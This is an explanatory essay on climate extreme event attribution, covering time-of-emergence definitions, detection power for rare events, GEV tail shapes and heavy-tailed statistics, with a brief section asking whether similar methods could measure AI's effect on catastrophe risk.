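# Time of emergence and attribution of changes in climate extremes, and what could transfer to AI-driven catastrophe risk

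## Extremes, forcing and statistical power: the background

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how far human influence has changed the odds or severity of rare weather events such as heatwaves, floods and droughts. It grew out of older work on slow changes in the average climate. Its central statistical difficulty is that weather records contain few examples of rare events. A flood with a 1% chance each year is absent from about six out of ten 50-year records, and if its chance doubled to 2%, it would still be absent from more than a third of them. Learning whether a once-a-century event has become more likely by counting occurrences therefore seems to require centuries of data, and few weather stations have run for even two centuries.

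Climate scientists still make such claims, often with good reason, by using information from outside the count. Every way of doing this requires some assumption that using the count alone would not.

### Annual maxima and their tails

Statisticians often reduce a long daily record to its annual maxima, such as the temperature of each year's hottest day or the rainfall on its wettest. The return period of an event is the average wait between events of at least that size, and it equals one divided by their annual probability. Because it is an average, an event with a return period of 100 years has only a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given century. Return periods also change as the climate changes. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025), the chance that the year's hottest day at Heathrow airport exceeds 35 °C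 rose from 4.5% in 1975 to 41.5% in 2025, so the return period fell from 22 years to about two and a half.

Averages of many values tend towards the bell curve. The largest of many values tends, under fairly general conditions, towards a different family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. Smith, in *Detection and Attribution of Extreme Weather Events*, a review for a statistics handbook, gives its formula, from which the probability that the annual maximum Y exceeds a level y follows as

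P(Y > y) = 1 − exp{ −(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) }

for levels at which the inner bracket is positive. The location parameter μ slides the whole distribution up or down. The scale parameter σ stretches it. The shape parameter ξ governs the tail, meaning the way the probability dies away at very high levels. A negative ξ puts a ceiling on the variable, at μ − σ/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula passes into a limiting form in which each further step upwards cuts the exceedance probability by roughly the same factor. With a positive ξ the probability falls only as a power of the level, and the power, 1/ξ, is the tail exponent.

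The table shows how much the shape parameter matters. The levels are in units of σ above μ, and the shape values are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Shape ξ | Tail | Typical example | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | bounded (ceiling at 5) | hottest day of the year | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | exponential | strongest wind of the year, as engineers often model it | 4.6 | 9.2 |
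| +0.2 | heavy | wettest day of the year in many places | 7.5 | 26.5 |

Unfortunately the shape parameter is also, as Smith notes, the hardest of the three to estimate.

### Forcing and internal variability

The record of global mean temperature since the mid-nineteenth century fluctuates from year to year, partly because the Pacific swings between its warm El Niño phase and its cool La Niña phase. Fluctuations like these, which would continue even if nothing outside the climate system changed, are the system's internal variability, or noise. A forcing is an outside driver that changes the system's statistics, such as greenhouse gases or the sulphur particles from power stations, which cool the planet. Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007) explain in *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate* that scientists compare forcings by their effect on the Earth's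 energy budget. Some forcings are natural, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. They are not part of internal variability because they act on the climate from outside.

The forced signal is the part of the temperature change caused by the forcing. A thermometer records only the sum of signal and noise, so separating them requires other information. The Royal Statistical Society compares the observed series with two simulated ones, the first with human and natural drivers and the second with natural drivers alone. All three are close until around 1930, after which the natural-only series diverges from the other two. The gap between the simulated series is an estimate of the human part of the signal. A forced signal's time of emergence is the date from which it exceeds a stated measure of the noise and stays above it.

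The size of the noise is itself uncertain, so testing whether a change is more than chance relies partly on climate models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, noted in its fourth assessment (IPCC (2007)) that the instrumental record is too short to estimate internal variability over decades reliably. Researchers therefore usually estimate it from long control simulations, in which a climate model runs with no change in forcing. They then check that the variability left in the observations, after removing the estimated response to forcing, looks compatible with the simulations.

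### False alarms, missed changes and power

Detection means showing that something has changed by more than internal variability explains. A detection test can give a false alarm, reporting a change where there is only noise, or it can miss a real change. Researchers normally fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The power of the test is then the probability that it detects a real change.

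Counting rare events gives little statistical power to detect a change in their probability. If an event's annual probability has doubled from exactly 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, and 50 years of data are available since the change, a test must require at least three events to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. At the doubled rate, three or more events occur in 50 years only about 8% of the time, so the test would usually miss the change. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 900 years of data, even if the old probability were known exactly, which is never the case in practice.

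Even changes that look obvious can fail such a test. At Heathrow the annual maximum temperature passed 35 °C once in the 32 years from 1960 to 1991 and six times in the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. If those seven hot years had fallen at random across the whole record, there would have been about a 6% chance of six or more landing in the later period, which just misses the usual 5% standard. Counting hot years discards a lot of information, because a summer that peaked at 34.9 °C counts the same as one that peaked at 28 °C. The Royal Statistical Society's figures of 4.5% and 41.5% look much firmer. They come from a model fitted to every year's maximum against global temperature, and the extra precision depends on the model having the right form for that relationship.

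A study can miss a change because its record is too short or because it measures the wrong thing. The IPCC gives the example of global mean precipitation, which may hardly respond to greenhouse gases because some latitudes become wetter while others dry out. False alarms can also come from the choice of what to test. People ask whether climate change contributed to a drought because the drought was extraordinary, and an event chosen for being extraordinary will look improbable under any description of the old climate. This is selection bias, which the usual significance levels do not account for.

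### Detection and attribution

Attribution is the further step of estimating how much of a change, or of an event's probability, is due to a given cause. A change can be detected without being attributed. Hot days at an airport might become more frequent because the planet is warming or because runways and buildings have spread around the thermometer, and the count of hot days alone can't distinguish between these causes. The Royal Statistical Society attributes the Heathrow increase to human influence only on the stated assumption that nothing else differed between the two periods.

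Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the climate to settle what caused a change, so the IPCC adopted a working standard with two conditions. The detected change must be consistent with the expected response to the full set of forcings, and it must be inconsistent with physically plausible explanations that leave out important forcings. The second condition is the more important test, and its reliability depends on which rival explanations are considered.

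Whether attribution can succeed without detection is more contentious. *Introduction and Conceptual Framework*, an appendix on method in a 2017 US climate assessment, defines a change as detectable if internal variability alone would produce it less than about 10% of the time, and normally requires a detectable change before attribution. Dessler describes apparent exceptions in a 2026 draft textbook chapter. Good records of tropical cyclones go back only to the 1970s, which may be too short a period to establish a trend, yet several groups have estimated that climate change increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall over Houston in 2017 by about 20%.

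The two positions are closer than they look. In 2016 the US National Academies also required detection, but allowed it to come either from the event type itself or from "appropriately related climate variables". For Harvey, the related variable is temperature. Scientists have detected the warming beyond reasonable doubt, and physics connects it to the rain, because warmer air can hold more water vapour. Scientists can therefore attribute an event like Harvey without detecting a trend in hurricanes, provided they have detected a change earlier in the causal chain and trust the mechanism that links it to the event. In Dessler's view, an attribution study should not be believed without such a mechanism.

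### The counterfactual world

Researchers quantify a cause's contribution to an event by comparing the actual world with a counterfactual world without that cause. Let p₁ be the event's probability in the actual world and p₀ its probability in the counterfactual one. The probability ratio, also often called the risk ratio or relative risk, is p₁/p₀. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁, or 1 minus the reciprocal of the probability ratio.

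Suppose a flood now has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and would have had a 1 in 100 chance without human influence. The probability ratio is 2 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.5. Over a very long run of years like the present one, half the floods would be in excess of the number expected without human influence, but nobody could say which half. Allen and colleagues could therefore say both that human influence played a substantial role in causing the European heatwave of 2003 and that attributing any single weather event to human influence is impossible in principle. These statements are consistent because "causing" here means adding to the risk, while attributing an event would mean showing that it could not have happened otherwise.

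The two measures contain the same information, but the fraction is harder to interpret in some cases. Probability ratios of 10 and 100 correspond to fractions of 0.9 and 0.99, which look almost the same. When the cause has made an event less likely, the fraction is negative and can no longer be read as a share. Smith reports that the 2016 National Academies review recommended the ratio for reasons like these.

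The fraction of attributable risk comes from epidemiology, where the comparison is easier to defend because researchers can observe thousands of smokers and thousands of non-smokers. Climate scientists have only one Earth and cannot observe an unwarmed copy of it. Allen and colleagues themselves asked whether a concept developed for populations can apply to an unprecedented change in a single system, and whether imperfect computer models can stand in for the unwarmed Earth. Much of the field's later work has been an attempt to answer these questions.

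### From global averages to single events

The first attribution studies examined global temperature rather than extremes. They used a method originated by the German physicist Klaus Hasselmann, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for this work. The method searches observations for a "fingerprint", the pattern of change that a given forcing should produce. As Tandon (2024) recounts in *Q&A*, a history of the field, the IPCC concluded in 1990 that the data could not yet support attributing even a large part of the observed warming to the enhanced greenhouse effect. By 2001, partly because the record was longer, it could state that such studies consistently found a human signal in the previous 35 to 50 years.

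Global averages do little direct harm, however, and the next step came from asking whether anyone could ever be sued for damaging the climate. The Oxford physicist Myles Allen took up that question in 2003 in a short *Nature* article, *Liability for climate change*, and proposed the fraction of attributable risk as the quantity to estimate. That summer a heatwave killed some 70,000 people in Europe, and in 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Allen applied the idea to it.

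In Smith's account, the team first averaged June-to-August temperatures over a region reaching from the Atlantic to 40° east and from 30° to 50° north. Using such a large area made the choice of event less tailored to the heatwave, and models match observations better over large areas. The team then used a fingerprint analysis to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that human influence had not warmed the region's summers. Finally, they estimated the chance of a summer more than 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 mean. This threshold was only just above the previous record, and they chose it over the 2.3 °C reached in 2003 because it was more conservative. The estimates were about 1 in 250 with human influence and 1 in 1,000 without it, which gives a probability ratio of 4 and a fraction of attributable risk of 0.75. The uncertainty was wide, and the team published the more modest claim that human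 influence had very likely at least doubled the risk.

Only one summer since 1851 had crossed that threshold, so the ratio of 4 could not have come from counting events. The statistical power came from a detected shift in average summer temperatures and from a climate model's estimate of how much summers vary around the average. This approach assumed that the warming had moved the mean and left the variability unchanged, as the IPCC noted in its review of the study. There was already some evidence that European summer temperatures had also become slightly more variable, which could have raised the chance of extremes further.

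Hundreds of studies have followed, and researchers have sometimes disagreed. Some argued that the Russian heatwave of 2010 was mainly caused by a stalled weather system that was not necessarily connected to climate change. In 2026, when the National Academies updated their review, Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that human influence was clearly detectable in several important categories of extremes.

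### The same question about AI

Artificial intelligence might also act as a forcing on the risk of wars, epidemics, cyber disasters or accidents. Could the same techniques show that it has changed this risk? The casualties of such events follow heavy-tailed distributions, generally with much heavier tails than rainfall. Most events are small, and a handful account for most of the deaths. Half a century without a very large event may therefore mean that the risk has fallen, or only that the next one has not yet come. As with the climate, there is only one world to observe, but here there is no physical model to simulate what would have happened without AI.

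## How the time of emergence is defined and calculated

To put a date on emergence, researchers have to choose how to estimate the forced signal, how to measure the noise and how far the signal must exceed it. In the simplest case the signal grows by a fixed amount b each year and the noise has a standard deviation σ. If the threshold is k standard deviations, the signal reaches it after

T = kσ/b

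years. Take a place that warms by 0.02 °C a year, where winters vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. The warming there equals one standard deviation after 30 years and two after 60. Most of the work lies in finding b and σ for a real place, where the warming is uneven and comes mixed with noise.

### Signal-to-noise ratios

Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, worked with 15 climate models, each of which had simulated the years 1950 to 2099. For the signal they took one run of each model and regressed the temperature of each grid box, a cell of 5° by 5°, on that model's global mean temperature, which they had first smoothed with a polynomial. The fitted line gives the local signal as

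S(t) = a·G(t) + c,

where G(t) is the smoothed global temperature and both are changes from the 1986–2005 average. If a place warms by 1.5 °C for every degree of global warming, then a is 1.5 and the local signal is the smooth global curve stretched by half.

The regression extracts a fairly clean signal from a single noisy run because global temperature fluctuates much less than the temperature of any one place, and because it uses 150 years of data to estimate only two numbers. When Hawkins and Sutton repeated the calculation on ten runs of the same model, the emergence dates in their three test regions had a standard deviation of less than three years.

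The method assumes that local temperature changes in proportion to global temperature. Hawkins and Sutton thought this assumption had worked well for the past but might fail if greenhouse gases and sunlight-blocking particles began to follow different trends. Climate scientists still rely on it heavily. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, use it in a machine-learning substitute for climate models. They concede that using global temperature to represent every forcing is an oversimplification, because it ignores where a forcing acts and how slowly the climate responds. They also note that other variables are less closely proportional to global temperature than local temperature is.

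Hawkins and Sutton calculated the noise as the year-to-year standard deviation of annual or half-yearly means in each model's pre-industrial control run. The time of emergence is the first year in which S divided by the noise exceeds 1, or 2 for a stricter standard. If temperatures follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1 means that an average year now reaches a temperature that only one year in six used to reach. At a ratio of 2, an average year reaches a temperature that only one year in 44 used to reach.

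They chose a ratio over plain degrees of warming because crops, ecosystems and societies adapt to the variability they are used to. Warming therefore emerges early where the weather is steady, even if the warming is modest. In many tropical regions, the ratio in the median model passed 1 by about 2020 and 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics did not reach 2 until after 2060.

The models' emergence dates vary widely around these medians. In each of the three land regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined closely, the dates were spread over at least 30 years, and in some over as many as 60. This is partly because the models warm by different amounts, with a range of up to 4 °C by 2040 at high latitudes. The noise also differs between models, by up to a factor of three in standard deviation. Giving every model either the median signal or the median noise did not consistently narrow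 the spread of dates, so a better estimate of how fast the planet warms would not be enough to determine the local date.

### Comparing whole distributions

A signal-to-noise ratio works better for seasonal averages than for extremes, because extremes do not usually follow a bell curve and their spread or tail may change as well as their centre. King, Donat and colleagues (2015) therefore compared entire distributions in *The timing of anthropogenic emergence in simulated climate extremes*.

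The study used 23 runs of six models, covering 1860 to 2099 with high future emissions. For each run, grid box and season, it collected quantities such as the hottest day, the coldest night and the wettest day. The 51 values from 1860 to 1910, when human influence was still small, formed the baseline. The study used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare every 20-year window from 1920 onwards with that baseline.

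The test works as follows. For any temperature x, compute the share of baseline years whose hottest day was below x, and the same share for the 20 years in the window. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. If the two samples came from the same distribution, that difference would be small, and how small depends only on the number of years in each. By the formula in Schuhen, Iles and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of climate change signal in CMIP6 extreme indices*, it has to exceed

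1.358 × √((51 + 20)/(51 × 20)) ≈ 0.36

for significance at the 5% level. For two bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.36 corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. In practice, then, the test sets a bar not far from a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, but without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. It is not especially sensitive to the far tail. King and colleagues found that emergence mostly reflected a shift of the whole distribution, though changes of shape may have contributed.

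King and colleagues dated emergence to the first year of the earliest window that differs from the baseline, provided that every later window also differs. Without this condition, there would be many false alarms, because about 160 overlapping windows are each tested at the 5% level and a few unusual decades could easily be mistaken for a lasting change. However, nobody can fully apply the condition to a record that ends today, because the later windows do not exist yet. Even in the simulations, King and colleagues disregarded any emergence after 2060 because too few windows remained to confirm it. A single window that fails to differ by chance can also delay the calculated emergence of a real change by decades. For this reason, Schuhen and colleagues required only 95% of the later windows to differ.

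In the simulations, hot and cold extremes had already emerged over much of the land by the time of the study, first in the tropics. They generally emerged somewhat later than seasonal average temperatures in the same place, because the single hottest day varies more than the seasonal average. Precipitation extremes did not emerge this century over most land, although heavy winter precipitation was emerging, or about to, across much of Eurasia and North America. Global averages of these extremes emerged sooner because much of the local noise cancels. The averages for the hottest and coldest days emerged before 2014 in every run, and the average for the wettest days emerged around 2000 in the median run.

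To check that human influence was responsible, King and colleagues applied the test to simulations with only natural forcings. At every grid box, most of these runs showed no emergence. This supports a human cause, but the check covered average temperatures, not extremes, and a sizeable minority of runs could still have shown false emergence.

In real records, a test that detects any change in a distribution will also detect changes caused by a new thermometer. King and colleagues examined several long station records and found that instrument changes had made some appear to emerge too early, and that others had too little documentation to trust. Moving a station can have the same effect as changing an instrument. Record-keepers adjust for such breaks, but they often correct only the mean, which can leave the extremes wrong.

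King and colleagues used the Central England temperature series, whose history is unusually well documented and whose daily maxima and minima go back to 1878. Neither the series nor the models for the same grid box showed clear permanent emergence. Yet they note that other researchers had already attributed the recent warming of central England's annual mean temperature to human influence.

### When a trend becomes significant

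A change can be attributed without having emerged because the two tests use different comparisons. Emergence, as defined so far, compares the signal with year-to-year variation, which stays the same size however long the record is, whereas detection compares an estimated trend with its uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. The climate website Skeptical Science makes this point about an IPCC table of emerged changes, which readers can easily mistake for a list of detected changes.

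In *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017) proposed dating emergence by statistical significance instead of a fixed signal-to-noise threshold. They objected that a fixed threshold does not correspond to any particular level of confidence. Their rule also has the advantage of a short formula that can be derived in a few steps.

Suppose that temperature rises by b a year, and that each year adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. After n years, the slope of the best-fitting straight line has a standard error of

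σ × √(12/(n³ − n)) ≈ σ × √(12/n³).

The error falls quickly with n, for two reasons. More years mean more data points, which cuts it by a factor of √n, and the points also span a longer stretch of time, which cuts it by a further factor of n. The trend is significant at the 5% level once it is about twice its standard error. Setting b = 2σ√(12/n³) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.6 × (σ/b)^(2/3).

Li and colleagues give the example of winters near London in a climate model, with noise of 0.6 °C and a trend of 0.02 °C a year. The ratio σ/b is 30, for which the formula gives about 35 years. They report 41 years, though, which means emergence in 2011 when counted from 1970. Rounding probably explains most of the difference. They also report that the London signal takes 74 years to reach twice the noise, which implies a ratio closer to 37, for which the formula gives 40 years. An unrounded trend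 of 0.016 °C a year would produce that higher ratio.

The power of two-thirds makes this rule less sensitive to noise than a fixed threshold. If the noise triples, the time to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio also triples, but the time to a significant trend only about doubles. Regional differences in noise can still change that time by decades. In the same model, the standard deviation of winter temperature is 0.2 °C near Jakarta and 2 °C in central Siberia. If both places warmed at London's rounded rate, the trend would become significant after 17 years in Jakarta and 78 in Siberia.

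Li and colleagues checked the formula against 30 runs of one climate model that differed only in their internal variability. For each grid box, they found the first year from which at least 29 of the 30 runs showed a trend in the direction of the forced signal. The resulting maps closely resembled those from the formula, but this test did not require the trends to be statistically significant. On the date given by the formula, the true trend equals twice its standard error. Because estimates scatter on both sides of the true trend, only about half of all possible records would show a significant trend by then, which means the power is about 50%. For 80% power, the true trend must be about 2.8 standard errors. This raises the constant from 3.6 to about 4.5 and, with the rounded inputs, the wait in London from 35 years to 44.

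The formula also assumes that the forced trend is linear and that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. Li and colleagues used only 1970–2015 partly because the simulated warming was roughly linear over that period. The short version also assumes that the noise is independent from year to year. This is reasonable for temperature over most land, and the full equation accounts for correlation where it exists. If the noise in successive years had a correlation of 0.5, the trend would take about 44% longer to emerge.

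### How far the date moves

The table applies five rules to the same simulated London winters. The figures of 41 and 74 years come from Li and colleagues. The others follow from a noise-to-trend ratio of 37, assuming that winters are independent.

| Rule for emergence | Years after 1970 |
|---|---|
| Signal exceeds twice the noise of 20-year averages | 17 |
| Signal exceeds the noise of single winters | 37 |
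| Trend equals the 5% significance threshold | 41 |
| Trend has an 80% chance of being significant | 50 |
| Signal exceeds twice the noise of single winters | 74 |

Averaging makes the biggest difference here. Some researchers before Hawkins and Sutton measured the noise in 20-year averages. These vary much less than single years, so the signal emerges much sooner, in this example before even one 20-year average is complete. Hawkins and Sutton preferred single years, despite the later dates, because they considered year-to-year variability more relevant to people who have to adapt.

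The time of emergence also depends on the baseline. Hawkins and Sutton measured change from 1986–2005 because they thought planners care about departures from the recent past. King and colleagues objected that using a recent baseline assumes society has fully adapted to a climate that had already changed. With their baseline of 1860–1910, all the warming of the twentieth century counts towards emergence, so emergence comes earlier. Few observational records go back that far, so a study that relies on observations has to use a baseline that already contains some human influence.

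Lower emissions delay emergence and make its date harder to predict. In the lowest of the three scenarios that Hawkins and Sutton compared, temperature rises so slowly that it stays near the threshold for a long time, so small differences between models in signal or noise produce large differences in the crossing date. Likewise, in the formula T = kσ/b, halving b doubles the error in T caused by any error in σ.

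### When the models get the signal wrong

Errors in climate models carry over into all these calculations. An example comes from the Southern Hemisphere's winter storm tracks, the belts of ocean and land over which mid-latitude storms travel. In *The intensification of winter mid-latitude storm tracks in the Southern Hemisphere*, Chemke, Ming and Yuval (2022) compared 16 climate models with three reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model. They measured storminess by the kinetic energy of passing weather systems. The signal was the trend since 1979, calculated over longer and longer periods, and the noise was two standard deviations of trends of the same length in control runs.

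The intensification emerged in the late 1990s or early 2000s in the reanalyses, but in the models it emerges around 2050 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 years between models. Storminess in the most recent decade was about 12% above its 1980–1999 level in the reanalyses but only 2% above in the models. The models do not reach 12% until about 2080.

Chemke and colleagues found that the models' trends over 10, 20 and 30 years vary about as much as those in the reanalyses. The models' noise was therefore roughly right, but their emergence date was still half a century later than in the reanalyses. A control run can't reveal this kind of error, because it contains no forced signal.

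However, the date of 2000 is less certain than it seems. Kang, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the reanalysis-model discrepancy in Southern Hemisphere winter storm track trends*, compared eight reanalyses and found that their trends differed from each other by more than the models' did. Some of the trends were not statistically significant. The far south has few ground observations, so the reanalyses depend heavily on the method used to produce them.

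Six of the eight trends, including those of the newest reanalyses, still lay outside the central 80% of the models' range. Kang and colleagues traced part of the gap to sea-surface temperatures, because the models fail to reproduce the recent cooling of the Southern Ocean and a cooling pattern in the tropical Pacific. Models given the observed sea temperatures produced significantly stronger storm trends. Chemke and colleagues had tried the same correction and found only a modest improvement. The models probably underestimate the intensification and therefore show it emerging too late, but how many years too late depends on which reanalysis is most accurate.

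### Emergence by warming level

A calendar date of emergence depends on how a place responds to global warming and how fast the world warms, both of which are uncertain. Hawkins and Sutton separated these uncertainties by also expressing emergence as the rise in global mean temperature at which the local signal crosses its threshold. If a region's signal emerges at 1 °C of further warming, it emerges early under high emissions and late or never under low emissions, but the 1 °C figure does not change. This removes most of the uncertainty about emissions from the estimate. Models still disagree about local signal and noise, and Hawkins and Sutton found wide ranges.

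Gampe, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2024) have since used warming levels for temperature and rain extremes in *Applying global warming levels of emergence to highlight the increasing population exposure*. Using warming levels makes it easy to compare who experiences a changed climate first. According to *How Uneven Are Changes to Impact Relevant Climate Hazards*, people in high-income countries would need up to 3.0 °C of global warming to experience the same relative change in extreme heat that people in low-income countries experience at 1.5 °C. This is largely because many poorer countries lie in the tropics, where temperatures vary little.

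Warming levels rely on the same assumption as Hawkins and Sutton's regression, that the local climate at a given global temperature is the same however the world reached that temperature. This assumption is more likely to hold for heat than for rain.

### Where extremes have emerged

Observations confirm the broad pattern for average temperature. Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, found that many regions already have a climate that would have been unfamiliar to their inhabitants in the late nineteenth century. The signal is clearest in the tropics, although the northern mid and high latitudes have warmed most. King (2024) found that in many areas, changes in observed temperature and rainfall considered together emerged several decades earlier than changes in temperature alone, with weaker signals for extremes.

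Schuhen and colleagues produced the most recent global results for extremes, testing 27 measures of heat, cold and rain in 21 current-generation models. They used 1850–1900 as the baseline and gave more weight to models that reproduce past climate well and are not near-copies of others. In the weighted median, the hottest day and the warmest night of the year emerged between 1930 and 1990 in the tropics, between 1970 and 2010 in the southern mid-latitudes, and between 1990 and 2010 in the northern mid-latitudes. Future emissions hardly affect these dates because nearly all of them are in the past.

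Larger changes in cold extremes do not necessarily emerge earlier. Under high emissions, the coldest night of the year warms by up to 15 °C in the far north by the end of the century, more than anywhere else, but this warming emerges no earlier there than in many tropical regions because northern winters vary so much. Changes in the number of unusually cold nights emerge sooner than changes in the temperature of the coldest night, as early as 1910–1930 in parts of the tropics, because the count draws on every night of the year rather than just one.

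Internal variability also makes the date of emergence uncertain within a single model. Schuhen and colleagues illustrate this for the hottest day in northern Europe, using 40 runs of one model with the same forcing. In 85% of the runs, the test shows a significant difference starting with the 1981–2000 window. The other runs have the same underlying signal but a different sequence of hot and cool years. The real world has only one such sequence, so even a perfect model could give only a range for the observed date.

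In the median of the models, rainfall on the wettest day of the year emerges only under high emissions and only after 2030, chiefly in the northern high latitudes, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau. Under low emissions it emerges in no region before 2070, and in many places some models show it emerging and others do not. Even under low emissions, this rainfall increases by roughly 8% on average over all land, but that is small compared with the usual differences from year to year. Schuhen and colleagues stress that changes can matter for people without emerging.

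Changes in heavier rain emerge later than changes in lighter rain. A change in the number of days with at least 20 mm of precipitation takes longer to emerge than a change in days with at least 10 mm, which takes longer than a change in days with at least 1 mm. Even the wettest day of the year is a fairly mild extreme, since it occurs every year. King and colleagues chose such measures because a 20-year window holds too few once-a-century downpours for a comparison, and hurricanes and the losses they cause are even harder to compare.

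## Why rare and heavy-tailed extremes emerge late

Rare extremes emerge late partly because records contain so few of them and partly because of the shape of the distribution's tail. A shift that makes a record heatwave seven times as likely can leave the odds of the largest losses almost unchanged.

### How many years a count needs

The figure of roughly 900 years for detecting a doubled once-a-century event comes from a short calculation. Suppose researchers know that the old annual probability was exactly 1 in 100, and that it has since doubled. In n years at one site they should expect n/100 events if nothing has changed and 2n/100 if the risk has doubled. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the mean, so it is easiest to compare the two expectations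 on a square-root scale, where the gap between them is

√(2n/100) − √(n/100) ≈ 0.0414 × √n.

To keep false alarms at 5%, a one-sided test needs a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the old expectation. For 80% power, the new expectation must be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. The two expectations must therefore differ by about 2.49 standard deviations. Since the standard deviation is ½, the difference is about 1.24, which gives √n ≈ 30 and n ≈ 900.

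Exact Poisson probabilities give nearly the same answer. The test first reaches 80% power after 906 years, when 9 events are expected at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and at least 15 are required to detect a change. Power dips each time the required number rises by one, so it stays above 80% only from a little over 1,000 years.

For an old return period T and a probability ratio r, the same steps give

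n ≈ T × (1.24/(√r − 1))².

The detection time is proportional to the return period, so a doubling in the frequency of a 10-year event takes about 90 years to detect. The detection time is even more sensitive to the size of the change. The test needs about 300 years to detect a tripling in the frequency of a 100-year event, but about 3,000 years to detect a 50% increase.

These estimates are optimistic, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. If researchers have to estimate it from an equally long record before the change, they need about 1,800 years of data both before and after. The wait would be longer still for events that cluster in some decades, as hurricanes do.

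### Rain that falls every year

The same difficulty appears at return periods far shorter than a century. Frei and Schär (2001), in *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, simulated records of daily rain events and tested each for a trend with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change over time. With 100 years of counts for one season and a change in frequency by a factor of 1.5, 60% of the simulated records showed a significant trend for events with a 30-day return period. Only 20% did for events with a 100-day return period, even though these happen almost once per season of about 90 days.

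They then looked for trends at 113 Swiss rain gauges with data from 1901 to 1994. The 30-day events had become significantly more frequent in winter and autumn at many stations. Trends in events with return periods longer than 100 days were mostly not significant, but the tests had so little power that this would be expected even if the rarer events had increased just as much.

Fitting a GEV distribution to every year's maximum uses more of the data than counting does, but Frei showed in *Statistical Limitations for Diagnosing Changes in Extremes from Climate Model Simulations* that the benefit is limited. Frei specified an old and a new climate, drew 30 annual maxima from each, fitted a GEV to each sample, and checked whether the new estimate of a given extreme fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the old one. Frei repeated this many times to find the power, which is the share of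 trials that detected the change.

With 30 years of data, a doubling in the frequency of a 5-year event was significant about half the time. For a 50-year event, a doubling was significant less than 20% of the time, and even a fivefold change was significant less than half the time. With 90 years of data, the doubling for the 5-year event was detected more than 90% of the time, but a threefold change in the 50-year event was still detected less than half the time. Estimating the 50-year level requires extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data, where it is more uncertain.

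Frei recommended studying moderately rare events as well as extreme ones, but warned that results from the moderately rare events may not apply to the far tail. That depends on the tail's shape and how the forcing changes it.

### What the tail does to a shift

Suppose a forcing raises the location parameter of a GEV distribution by one scale unit, from μ to μ + σ, and changes nothing else. The table shows how much more likely the former 100-year and 1,000-year events become. The last column applies the counting formula to the 100-year event, with an exact calculation in the first two rows because the counts there are small.

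| Shape ξ | Former 100-year event: probability ratio | Former 1,000-year event: probability ratio | Years of counting to detect the change in the 100-year event |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.4 | 19 | 60 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 56,000 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 6 million |

With a shape of −0.2, the old 100-year level lies only 3 scale units above μ and 2 below the ceiling, so a shift of one unit is large. The shift raises the ceiling from 5 units to 6. A level of 5 units, which no year could exceed before, is now exceeded about once in 3,100 years, so its probability ratio is infinite. With a shape of 1, the 100-year level lies 98 units above μ, and the same shift makes hardly any difference. The probability ratio therefore grows with rarity when the tail is bounded and shrinks with rarity when it is heavy.

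Not every forcing works by addition, though. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which tends to increase rainfall by a percentage. In a pure power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), multiplying every event's size by s gives

P(sX > x) = P(X > x/s) = s^α × P(X > x).

Exceedances of any threshold therefore become s^α times as frequent. With a tail exponent α of 5, which corresponds to a shape parameter of 0.2, making every event 8% larger makes exceedances 47% more frequent. With an exponent of 1, the same change makes them only 8% more frequent. If casualties had a tail exponent of 0.5, doubling the size of every disaster would make exceedances only 41% more frequent.

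A fall in the exponent itself raises the frequency of larger events by a larger factor. If α falls from 1 to 0.9, events ten times the size at which the tail begins become 1.26 times as frequent, those a thousand times that size become twice as frequent, and those a million times that size become four times as frequent. Most of the extra danger therefore comes from events too rare to count, while the common events that make up most of the record barely change in frequency. Even if the tail follows a power law exactly and the old exponent is known, detecting this change with 80% power takes almost 600 events.

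Heavy tails also make the signal-to-noise ratios used to date emergence unreliable. These ratios divide by a standard deviation, which is infinite when the tail exponent is 2 or less. Any finite record still has a finite standard deviation, but it keeps growing as larger events occur, so a longer record doesn't give a stable estimate of the noise.

Heat is the easiest case in nearly every respect. Its tail is bounded, warming shifts the whole distribution, and in the tropics the shift is large compared with the usual variation. Changes in rainfall are harder to detect because rainfall has a heavier tail and shifts less relative to its usual variation. Changes in losses and casualties are even harder to detect because they also depend on where an event strikes, how many people live there and how well they have prepared.

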